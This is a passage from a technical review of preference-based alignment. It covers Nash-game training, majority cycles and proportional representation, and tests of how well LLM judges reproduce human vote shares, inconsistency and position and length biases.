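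They also ran a simulation with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user made one choice, and an algorithm tried to discover the types and train a policy for each. For the two opposed types, the best-matching policies were 51.5 and 55.0 per cent accurate with two-way choices, and both were 58.4 per cent accurate with three-way choices. With the true types known and plenty of data, accuracy was 76.0 and 77.3 per cent. For the third type, accuracy was slightly lower with three-way choices (63.4 per cent) than with two-way choices (65.1 per cent). Three-way choices helped with the opposed types, as the theory predicts, but recovering the types from realistic amounts of data remained difficult.

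Developers can also identify a rater's weights by collecting many varied binary choices from that person. The number of choices needed grows with the number of weights, which could be very large for language. The standard game cannot use this information, however, because its payoff contains only pairwise shares. Even a judge that had learned each rater's type would have to average over the types before returning P(y ≻ y′ | x).

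### Strength of preference

A vote share also counts a slight preference the same as a strong one if both lead to the same choice. Shirali and colleagues prove that, when raters belong to several types, it is in general impossible to determine from anonymous comparisons which answer has the highest average reward.

One of their examples involves summaries. Three types of rater, equally common, give these rewards:

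| Rater type | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but if raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, it beats each of the others with 50.3 per cent of the vote. Shirali and colleagues use this example to criticise Direct Preference Optimization, but it applies equally to the game. An answer that beats every other is the equilibrium, so the policy would always write medium summaries, even though type C likes them only slightly and neither of the other types strongly favours them.

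Whether this is a mistake depends on the objective. Averaging rewards treats four points for one person as worth the same as four points for another, and many philosophers and economists doubt that such comparisons make sense. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average on mathematical grounds, but also say that how to combine people's interests is a social and policy question. A defender of the game can reply that one person, one vote is a reasonable rule, but would then be conceding that the game represents only one aspect of disagreement.

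Shirali and colleagues also find that knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person is enough for developers to estimate how much raters' rewards vary and correct DPO's loss accordingly. Saravanan and colleagues likewise rely on linking labels to individuals. A single judge's verdicts cannot be linked to individual raters.

### The case for proportional representation

In *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise a further objection that applies even when the vote shares are exact and everyone cares equally. They argue that a bare majority between two answers decides the policy entirely, under both reward maximisation and the unregularised game. If a few people change their minds, the policy switches to the other answer. Kim and colleagues would prefer the policy to give each answer a probability that reflects the share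 of people who like it best.

They formalise a weak version of this, in which the policy must give any answer that a group ranks first at least a certain fraction of that group's population share. The fraction can be small but must be greater than zero. They prove that the Nash equilibrium doesn't meet even this requirement.

The equilibrium would be hard to repair without giving up something else. Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can both guarantee this kind of representation and always choose an answer that beats every other by a majority whenever one exists. If raters split 51 to 49 between two answers, majority rule gives the second answer a probability of zero, which proportional representation forbids.

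Kim and colleagues drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons over 20 films from the rankings of 1,297 people and computed the policies directly. Reward maximisation and the game each won about 78 per cent of the time against a policy that picked films uniformly at random, but each gave zero probability to at least one film that some people ranked first. The most proportional version of Kim and colleagues' method won only 60 per cent of the time, but gave every such film at least 49 per cent of its proportional share on average. The game was less open to manipulation than reward maximisation. A group that misreported its rankings gained an average of 1.7 percentage points for its favourite under the game, compared with 5.5 under reward maximisation.

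A method given only pairwise shares can't always be proportional, because the shares don't always determine how many people rank each answer first. If half the population ranks three answers in the order A, B, C and the other half in the order C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and B is nobody's first choice. If the two halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but A is nobody's first choice.

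Sometimes the shares are enough. Kim and colleagues observe that the share of people who rank an answer first can't exceed that answer's lowest vote share against any rival. Consider this population:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 20% | B | C | A |
| 40% | C | A | B |

A beats B with a vote share of 0.8, B beats C with 0.6, and C beats A with 0.6. The lowest vote shares are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. An answer's share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest vote share, and first-choice shares must add up to one. Since the lowest vote shares also add up to one, they must equal the shares of first choices. A proportional policy would choose A with probability 0.4, B with 0.2 and C with 0.4.

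The Nash equilibrium assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to A, B and C. In a cycle of three answers, each answer's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, measured as the winner's probability minus one half. C gets the largest probability because A beats B by a margin of 0.3, while the other two margins are 0.1. Against this mixture, A wins with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.5, and so do B and C. A and C are the first choices of equally many people, yet the policy gives C three times as often as A.

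Proportionality by first choices also has weaknesses. If 10 per cent of raters prefer a factually wrong answer, many developers would not want the policy to give it 10 per cent of the time. In open-ended writing, almost every rater may have a different ideal answer, so first choices would be a poor guide to which answers most people find acceptable. The objection that the equilibrium is not proportional is most persuasive for matters of taste or values. It would apply equally if the oracle were a perfect poll of the population, so it concerns the equilibrium more than the judge.

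### What a hard verdict removes

Hard verdicts record only a win or a loss, so replacing vote shares with them removes information that the game does use. In the same population of 40, 20 and 40 per cent, suppose a judge always names the majority's choice and the training data record it as a certain win. Then A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. This is rock-paper-scissors, whose equilibrium gives each answer a probability of one third.

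| Answer | Raters who rank it first | Equilibrium with vote shares | Equilibrium with hard verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 33.3% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 33.3% |
| C | 40% | 60% | 33.3% |

The judge in this example always agrees with the majority, so it would score 100 per cent in a test against majority labels. But the policy it produces, an even mixture of the answers, is not the population's equilibrium, because always answering A would beat it with a probability of (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3, or about 57 per cent.

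Errors on close pairs can do more damage. If 60 per cent of the raters prefer C to A but the judge wrongly prefers A, then A beats both rivals and the cycle disappears. The equilibrium is then to answer A every time.

The usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy softens these jumps. Munos and colleagues build it into the game by subtracting τ · KL(π, μ) from the first player's payoff and adding the corresponding term for the opponent's policy. Here π is the first player's policy, μ is the reference policy, τ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They prove that the resulting game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

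With two answers and a reference policy that gives each a probability of one half, the equilibrium has a simple formula. Let p be the vote share of y against y′. The first player answers y with probability q, and the opponent does so with probability q′. Averaging over the four possible combinations gives

P(π ≻ π′) = ½ + (p − ½)(q − q′)

The opponent's choice only adds or subtracts a constant from the first player's point of view. The first player therefore maximises

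(p − ½) q − τ [ q log 2q + (1 − q) log 2(1 − q) ]

and setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

log [ q / (1 − q) ] = (p − ½) / τ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of answering y. By symmetry, the opponent chooses the same probability. The table shows the resulting probability of y for two strengths of the penalty:

| Vote share of y | Policy with τ = 0.1 | Policy with τ = 0.25 |
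|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 62% | 55% |
| 70% | 88% | 69% |
| 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Any majority, recorded as a hard verdict | 99.3% | 88% |

When τ = 0.1 and raters split 55 to 45 between two answers, a judge that outputs the true vote share produces a policy that gives the majority's answer 62% of the time and the minority's 38%. If the judge instead assigns the majority's answer a certain win, those figures become 99.3% and 0.7%.

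The right-hand column partly answers Kim and colleagues' objection. With τ = 0.25, the policy nearly matches the vote share unless the majority is large, so a regularised game can come close to proportional representation between two answers, but only if the oracle supplies the margins. With hard verdicts, the policy gives the same 88 per cent to an answer with 51 per cent support as to one with unanimous support. Changing τ would change both probabilities by the same amount.

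These calculations apply to a judge that always gives the same verdict on a given pair. Hard labels from randomly drawn people avoid the problem because their average recovers the vote share. The practical version of DNO can have the problem if GPT-4-Turbo gives the same responses the same ratings each time. SPPO avoids this particular loss by using PairRM's probabilities, but it gains little if those are already too close to 0 or 1.

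There is also an argument for discarding margins. *The Sign Estimator* (ICML 2026) proposes learning from which answer people prefer without fitting the exact strength of the preference. It proves that, under certain conditions, this recovers the direction of the population's average preference. That can happen, for example, when tastes are spread symmetrically around an average, because the majority on each pair then agrees with the average rater. The standard method, by contrast, can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

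That result supports using hard majority labels when a developer wants one summary of the population's taste. It doesn't show that such labels preserve a division of opinion, and majority cycles can't occur when tastes are spread symmetrically. The labels must also reflect a majority of people, so one judge's verdict can substitute for a human vote only if the judge reliably sides with that majority.

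### Why ratings within a query cannot form a cycle

DNO's rating step also rules out cycles before any verdict reaches the loss, because GPT-4-Turbo's scores rank the answers to each query. Allowing ties doesn't change this, since a cycle needs a strict preference at every step. In the population of 40, 20 and 40 per cent, any ranking of A, B and C contradicts at least one majority, as Liu and colleagues' theorem on scores implies. If one answer alone has the top score, the equilibrium of a game based on those scores is that answer instead of the mixture.

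In DNO, GPT-4-Turbo rates all the candidates for a prompt in one query, so the ratings form a single ranking without a cycle. Its scores seem to depend partly on the other answers in the query, so a cycle could appear if developers instead submitted A with B, then B with C, and then C with A.

Repeated queries to one model could also produce a majority cycle, since each query resembles a voter with a consistent ranking, and several such voters can create a cycle together. If GPT-4-Turbo rated the same three answers many times, and ranked them A, B, C in 40 per cent of the queries, B, C, A in 20 per cent and C, A, B in 40 per cent, the combined results would match the population exactly. But DNO rates each set of answers only once before moving on to new prompts and answers. There is also no particular reason to expect one model's rankings to vary between queries in the same proportions as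 opinions vary among people.

The DPO loss cannot represent a cycle within a single round, because it assigns each answer one number, based on how much more likely the answer has become. Shirali and colleagues show that, with plenty of data, these numbers rank answers by their average win rate against the alternatives in the dataset. If the alternatives come from the current policy, that average is P(y ≻ πₜ | x), the quantity that DNO's theoretical algorithm uses. This ranking changes as the policy changes, so training over several rounds can still respond to a cycle.

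So the loss could in principle work with cyclic preferences if the labels contained them. DNO's filtering and its gold responses complicate the comparison, since the alternatives no longer come only from the current policy. The more basic obstacle is that all pairs from a query agree with one ranking. Asking about each pair separately would remove that obstacle but require more queries.

### When the equilibrium should mix answers

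How much this matters depends on how often majority preferences are cyclic in practice. Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, but they assume that each rater has a strict ranking of all n answers, with no ties or inconsistencies. In the simplest case, which they use in the March 2025 version of their paper, raters draw their rankings independently and every ranking is equally likely, a condition social choice theorists call impartial culture.

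Under these assumptions, and with at least three raters, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

The equilibrium can be a single answer even when the preferences contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers in which three form a cycle and the fourth is preferred to each of them 51 to 53 per cent of the time, so the equilibrium is to give the fourth answer every time. When no answer beats all the others and no pair is tied, the equilibrium gives positive probability to at least three answers.

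They also prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the chance of such an overall winner shrinks in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where m is the number of raters and ⌈m/2⌉ is half that number, rounded up. With three raters this is 1/√n, and with any even number of raters it is 1/n. They conclude that the game will very probably preserve several answers when n is large.

The probabilities are lower for the number of answers that current methods compare. Three raters can rank three answers in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and only 12 of these, or 5.6 per cent, produce a cycle. With five answers, as in an SPPO round, three raters under impartial culture have no overall winner about 16 per cent of the time. A language model can write far more than five answers, but most of them are poor, and raters do not rank good and bad answers at random. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption mainly for subjective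 questions, where age, gender and culture may lead people to very different rankings.

When a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, the game does not protect the minority. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, two raters rank three answers y₁, y₂, y₃ and three raters rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. The equilibrium always gives y₃, which 60 per cent of the raters prefer to each of the others, although the other two raters put it last. A reward model would choose y₁, which everyone ranks first or second. Liu and colleagues count this against reward models because y₁ is not the majority's winner, but someone concerned about the minority might well prefer it.

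The theorems behind these probabilities assume at least three raters with independent rankings, but a single judge supplies at most one ranking. If its verdicts are consistent, they never form a cycle, and the answer it ranks highest is the equilibrium for every n. Drawing several verdicts from the same model doesn't provide independent raters, because the draws share its training and biases.

PairRM's form allows cyclic preferences, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The theorem about when the equilibrium mixes answers would still apply, because it makes no assumption about where the preferences come from. The policy would then mix A, B and C, but the variety would come from PairRM's inconsistency. Liu and colleagues rule out cycles within an individual rater because, they argue, a model could not be aligned with such a person.

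The judge in the defence at the start of this section, by contrast, has learned the vote shares of many people, so its preference function contains their cycles even though it is one model. Liu and colleagues' assumptions then apply to the people who supplied the labels, and the judge only has to reproduce their vote shares accurately. A judge that picked the right winner for each pair but got the margins wrong would preserve any cycle, but it could give the wrong mixture, which also depends on the margins.

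## Whether judges reproduce human disagreement

A judge that returned the exact vote shares of a group of raters would preserve everything about the group that the game uses. Researchers need several human labels for each pair of answers to measure how close real judges come, but many preference datasets contain only a few per pair or include only the majority's choice.

### How to compare a judge with a group of raters

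Researchers often report how frequently a judge picks the answer that most raters chose. Two other measures are more relevant to the game. The first is calibration. If a judge is well calibrated, the answers it gives about a 70 per cent chance of winning, for example, will taken together receive about 70 per cent of the human votes. The second is the distance between the judge's probability and the human vote share on each pair, averaged over all pairs.

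Suppose a test set has 100 pairs. On 60 of them, 95 per cent of raters prefer the same answer, and on the other 40 only 55 per cent do. The table shows the probability that four invented judges give to the majority's answer:

| Judge | Clear pairs | Divided pairs | Agreement with the majority | Average distance from the vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.55 | 100% | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.95 | 100% | 0.16 |
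| Uniform | 0.79 | 0.79 | 100% | 0.19 |
| Guessing | 0.95 | 0.95 on half, 0.05 on half | 80% | 0.18 |

Three of the judges agree with the majority on every pair, but only the accurate judge distinguishes clear pairs from divided ones. The uniform judge gives the majority's answer a probability of 79 per cent on every pair. It is also perfectly calibrated, because that answer receives 79 per cent of all votes, but its probability is wrong for each individual pair. The guessing judge does no better than chance on divided pairs, yet it agrees with the majority 80 per cent of the time. Scored against one randomly chosen label per pair, it would get 77 per cent, compared with a best possible score of 79.

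Agreement rates also favour judges that ignore minority preferences. If a population splits 70 to 30 between two answers, two randomly chosen raters agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a random rater 70 per cent of the time. A model can therefore appear to match people better than they match each other. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Max agreed with AlpacaEval's human labels 68.9 per cent of the time, and cites 65.7 per cent agreement between human annotators.

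Accuracy against single labels is hard to interpret for the same reason. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) compiled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers. On a test sample, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-4-Scout each picked the preferred answer 68 to 69 per cent of the time, as did a simple statistical model using nine features such as coherence and completeness. Without knowing how often people would agree on these pairs, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 31 to 32 per cent is the judges' error.

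### Judges on divided pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels for two datasets previously released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They could declare a tie, and they marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5.

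A pair counted as divided if raters preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. About 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 were divided. There were significant preferences on both sides in 11 per cent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 per cent in HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the divided pairs and classified the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38 per cent in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. Mistakes in the answers contributed to disagreement in only 14 and 24 per cent of pairs. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste instead of careless labelling. That seems plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text. Saravanan and colleagues explain that researchers would have to question the same person repeatedly to show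 that a rater's taste is stable.

Next, they trained Bradley-Terry reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on the majority's labels and some on every individual label. Training on every label should, in theory, teach a model the vote shares. They also tested two larger reward models trained by other groups, and a model of their own that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's score.

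The test had two parts. Accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that a rater chose. Detection is the chance that the model rates a strongly divided pair as more divided than a pair on which raters agree, so 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. For the single-score models, a small difference in score counts as a sign of division. On 500 held-out pairs from MultiPref, the results were:

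| Reward model | Accuracy | Detection of divided pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.494 |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.400 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 |

The first and last models are almost equally accurate, but only the last detects divided pairs better than chance, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have no reason to prefer either model.

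Training on every label made the Bradley-Terry model less confident in general, somewhat like the uniform judge in the invented example, but no better at identifying pairs on which raters disagreed. Even on pairs where MultiPref's raters agreed, its average probability for the answer it favoured fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

The model may well have failed because it saw only a few labels for each pair and had to learn from other pairs which kinds of difference divide people. The restriction to one score per answer doesn't explain the failure, because two scores can represent any vote share on a single pair. Four raters also give only a rough estimate of a vote share. If the population is evenly split, all four choose the same answer one time in eight, so people were probably divided on some of the "agreed" pairs too.

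Zhang and colleagues also tested a prompted judge, using the instructions from the benchmark Arena-Hard, which allow ties. They recorded how often it named a winner:

| Human labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters call a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Raters are divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Raters are strongly divided | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge distinguished ties from clear preferences to some extent, but it named a winner about as often when raters strongly disagreed as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would declare a tie when raters are divided. If the vote were 60 to 40, though, a tie would also be wrong for the game, and a probability of 0.6 would be better. Their test shows that this judge's verdicts do little to indicate whether raters disagreed, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities behind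 those verdicts would have indicated more.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) uses many more raters per item. Its data include 25 human ratings for each of 500 pairs of answers to 50 open-ended prompts, and 25 for each of 750 individual answers. The paper compares these with ratings from six leading reward models, four prompted judges (including GPT-4o), and 56 language models. Each language model's rating is the probability it assigns to the answer.

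In all three groups, the correlation with average human ratings fell substantially on the items that divided raters most, and also fell on answers that raters considered similar in quality. Some of this drop would occur with any imperfect judge. When raters are divided, the average human scores for two answers are close together, so the same amount of error in the judge's ratings lowers the correlation more.

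A correlation also can't show whether a judge's probabilities match vote shares. A judge that gave probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 for shares of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 would correlate perfectly with them. The 25 labels per pair would allow a direct check of calibration, which would be more informative for the game.

*Artificial Hivemind* mainly claims that different language models give very similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute three results behind this claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Those results concern the similarity of the answers, not the comparison with raters.

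Questions of taste may be especially hard for prompted models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on preparing data for reward models, compares how well different labelling methods agree with people. Labels from humans alone reached 81 per cent agreement on objective questions and 76 per cent on subjective ones. Labels from language models alone reached 75 and 63 per cent, so the models' shortfall was about twice as large on subjective questions.

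Some researchers measure how uncertain a judge is about the average human score. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) used the judge's past errors to put a range around each of its scores, wide enough to contain the rounded average of three human scores at least 90 per cent of the time. The average range included between 3.0 and 4.5 of the five possible scores for coherence, depending on the judge, and almost all five for fluency.

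Developers can use such a range to tell when not to rely on a score, but it doesn't show whether raters disagreed. Three ratings average 3 whether all of them are 3 or they are 1, 3 and 5.

### Whose side a judge takes

When raters are divided, a judge that picks a winner agrees with only some of them. Zhang and colleagues found consistent patterns in the judge's choices, whereas the effects of random choices would partly cancel out over many pairs. In divided pairs where one answer complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, the judge preferred the answer that complied in 68 per cent of cases and the refusal in 18 per cent, and rated the rest as ties.

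When the judge compared two refusals, answers that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77 per cent of the time, and answers that clearly stated an inability to comply won 22 per cent. In a separate test with ambiguous prompts, answers that covered more than one interpretation averaged 8.48 points out of 10, and answers that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94.

They also used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. On 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. The sample is small, and a model picked the prompts. The figures also don't include human vote shares, so the judge may sometimes have sided with a majority. Still, a policy trained on such verdicts would learn to comply even where a substantial minority of raters wanted a refusal.

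In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare people and models by the principles behind their choices. In one example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An answer can be medically accurate, refer the user to a doctor or reduce their anxiety, but a short one may not do all three well. Whoever labels the answers is free to decide which principle matters most, and Buyl and colleagues call this freedom discretion.

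To measure it, they ask which answer in each pair better follows each principle. When two principles favour different answers, the annotator's choice shows which principle took priority. Over many pairs, these choices give a set of priorities that they can compare across human annotators, reward models and prompted models. They apply the method to two safety datasets, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF.

Reward models fine-tuned on human preferences could come close to the human priorities. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used without such training, differed from them significantly. This suggests that a preference model trained on comparisons, like SPPO's judge, may reflect its raters' priorities better than a prompted model like DNO's. But the comparison did not include PairRM or GPT-4-Turbo with DNO's rubric, and safety questions are only part of what SPPO and DNO train on.

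Human labels are an imperfect standard here, since Buyl and colleagues found that annotators often used their discretion arbitrarily. A reward model can also reproduce the average priorities in a dataset while losing the differences between its raters. The study examines what values the labels contain and treats whose values they are as a separate question.

A judge that learns from pooled labels may not match any particular group. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with one of their Pew survey questions, which asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four possible replies from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers calculated which reply would win most often in pairwise comparisons among Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party.

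The third reply on the scale won, although each group ranked it only second or third. The example uses a survey and a formula instead of a trained judge, but reward models learn from the same kind of pooled comparisons.

To find out which countries, age groups or political groups a judge resembles, researchers need labels that record who each rater is. They can then calculate each group's vote share and measure the judge's distance from it. A judge's agreement with one dataset's raters doesn't show which groups it resembles, because those raters are rarely a representative sample. Jahan and colleagues, for example, drew most of their data from scores on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and part of the rest from people who chose to use the Chatbot Arena website. A judge could match these people closely and still predict the wider public's preferences poorly.

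### How often judges produce cycles

A judge could also reproduce human disagreement by having the same preference cycles as the raters. Testing this starts with measuring how often judges produce cycles. A judge that decided every pair by tossing a coin would produce a cycle among A, B and C 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes of the three comparisons are cycles.

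A preference for whichever answer comes first can have the same effect. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer, and a researcher asks about A then B, B then C, and C then A. The judge will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the researcher puts A before C in the last question, the cycle disappears. To avoid this problem, researchers can ask about each pair in both orders and average the results, which gives this judge a tie on every pair.

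*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges for non-transitive preferences on prompts from AlpacaEval, comparing the answers of three models at a time and querying the judge twice in each order. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0 per cent of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5 per cent when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 20.9 to 22.9 per cent of prompts in every set of models, not much below the rate expected from coin tossing.

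In SPPO and DNO, the judge compares answers from the same policy, which are probably closer in quality than answers from different models. The higher of GPT-4-Turbo's two figures may therefore be the better guide to training.

Other studies report very different rates, partly because they count different things:

| Study | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Prompts with inconsistent preferences among three answers | 4.0–8.5% |
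| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | As above | 20.9–22.9% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models | Sets of three summaries that form a cycle, judged for coherence | 0.8–4.1% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Sets of three long answers that form a cycle | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4-Scout | As above | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-flash | As above | 15.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Answers connected to others by a loop of wins and ties | 68.0% |

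A single tie can have a large effect on the figure for Qwen2.5-Max, so it may be less alarming than it looks. Yu and colleagues record a tie if the judge's verdict on two answers changes with the order in which they are presented, and they treat a tie as a link in both directions. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently from best to worst, except that its verdict on the best and the worst depends on which comes first. The wins then lead from the best answer down to the worst, and the tie leads back to the best. All seven answers count as part of a loop, a rate of 100 per cent, although no three of them form a cycle of wins.

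Gupta and Kumar's results look reassuring or worrying depending on whether cycles are counted per set of three summaries or per document. They had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When Llama-3.1-70B judged coherence, only 0.8 per cent of the sets of three formed a cycle, yet a third of the documents had at least one, because eight summaries contain 56 sets of three. In the worst case, with Mistral-Small-3.1 as the judge, 30 per cent of the sets for one document formed cycles.

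*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that inconsistency of this kind is common, varies between models and tasks, and is worse in weaker judges. The low rates for GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o fit that pattern. The experiments in the table didn't include PairRM, so they don't show how often it produces cycles on SPPO's answers. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles don't affect DNO, because DNO gets its ranking from a single query.

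### Which cycles depend on answer order

Balancing the order removes some cycles. For GPT-4-Turbo, Xu and colleagues found 17 to 44 per cent less inconsistency when they averaged both orders than when they showed each pair once in a random order. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased inconsistency. Its position bias was so strong that averaging the two orders often gave a probability near one half, where small variations can decide the winner.

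They then split the prompts by whether answer order changed at least one of the three verdicts. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it did on more than 96 per cent of prompts. GPT-4-Turbo was much less sensitive to order, and its inconsistencies were considerably more common on the prompts where order changed a verdict. But some also occurred on the other prompts, and answer order can't explain those.

A test of different prompts also suggests that the order of the answers is not the only cause of inconsistent preferences. When Xu and colleagues asked the judge to reason step by step before its verdict, the order had less influence, but inconsistent preferences became more common.

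Jahan and colleagues measured order effects in a separate test. Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-4-Scout, the two judges with the most cycles, each lost about two percentage points of accuracy when the answers swapped places, while GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed. Order effects may therefore account for part of the higher cycle rates of Gemini and Llama, though a comparison of only three judges is weak evidence.

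Ties can also create apparent inconsistency. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested judges on sets of four or five answers and recorded a tie whenever reversing the order of two answers changed the verdict. Most of the inconsistencies they found involved ties, as when a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. A judge without cyclic preferences could produce this pattern if it slightly prefers A to B and B to C, by margins too small to overcome the effect of order, and clearly prefers A to C.

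With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 15.2 per cent of the sets contained a violation. This fell to 4.4 per cent when Wang and colleagues decided each pair using the probabilities of the judge's verdicts in both orders. More than two thirds of the inconsistency came from how they had converted the judge's output into wins and ties. A training method that keeps probabilities may therefore avoid many of the violations found in studies that use hard verdicts.

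Researchers disagree about what causes the cycles that remain. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge may apply different criteria to different pairs, especially when the answers are similar in quality. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes filtering cyclic verdicts out of training data. It assumes that most cycles come from random error, but accepts that some may be genuine, for example when one answer is more accurate and another more creative. This resembles Tversky's explanation of inconsistency within one person.

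*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for another explanation, that a model's choices can come from several rankings, each internally consistent, and that cycles can appear when researchers combine repeated choices. If so, the model's cycles would be more orderly than random error, but the rankings still might not match those of any human group.

To replace human raters, a judge would have to produce cycles on the same answers as people do and in the same direction, not just at the same rate. Gupta and Kumar come closest to testing this. They reversed as few verdicts as possible to remove the judges' cycles, then compared the resulting rankings of the eight summarisation systems with the human ranking. Agreement on coherence rose slightly for one judge, fell slightly for another and stayed the same for two.

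They conclude that the cycles were mostly scattered noise. But their human standard was a ranking based on average scores, which can't contain a cycle. The test could therefore show whether removing the judges' cycles improved agreement with that ranking, but not whether a judge's cycle matched one among the raters.

### Cycles in human preferences

Majority cycles are harder to measure in people than in a judge, because measuring them in people takes many votes on all three pairs in a set. Suppose that two thirds of the population prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If three randomly chosen people label each pair, their majority votes form a cycle only about 42 per cent of the time. With 25 people per pair, the majority votes show the population's cycle about 88 per cent of the time.

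Small samples can also create false cycles. If the population is evenly split on every pair, the majority among any odd number of independent raters is effectively a coin toss, and a quarter of three-item sets will appear to contain a cycle. A count of cycles in human data is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of each majority and how many people rated each pair.

Some well-known claims about cycles in human preferences don't come from counting them. Liu and colleagues derive theirs from assumptions about how raters form rankings. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* built its cyclic datasets by changing the criterion between comparisons, so the cycles need not match the preferences of any real group of people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* cites earlier work for the claim that human preferences are often intransitive, but treats cycles in its own labels mainly as places where the data need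 checking.

Its pipeline compares human labels with a reward model's scores, and corrects labels or gives them less weight when they contradict the scores and create cycles. Yu and colleagues break the cycles in a judge's verdicts before using them to train another judge, and keep about 80 per cent of the data. Training on this data reduced the second judge's rate on their measure from 64.3 to 50.5 per cent and raised its agreement with people by 0.6 percentage points.

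Such cleaning makes sense if cycles are errors, and much of the evidence on prompted judges suggests that many of them are. But it could also remove genuine majority cycles, a risk that *Voting with the Graph* acknowledges for its own filter. A judge trained on cleaned labels could give more consistent verdicts but lose the cyclic preferences that were one of the original reasons for using a game.

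## Controlled tests of length, position and self-preference bias

A judge can also disagree with its raters in a consistent direction, for example by favouring long answers. To show that one feature is responsible, an experiment has to change only that feature. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports early tests of this kind on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. Those models are now obsolete, but later researchers have kept much of the method.

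### Length with the content held fixed

Longer answers often contain more information, so a judge that prefers them may be right. Zheng and colleagues ruled out that explanation with a "repetitive list" test. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list above the original one. A five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original answer.

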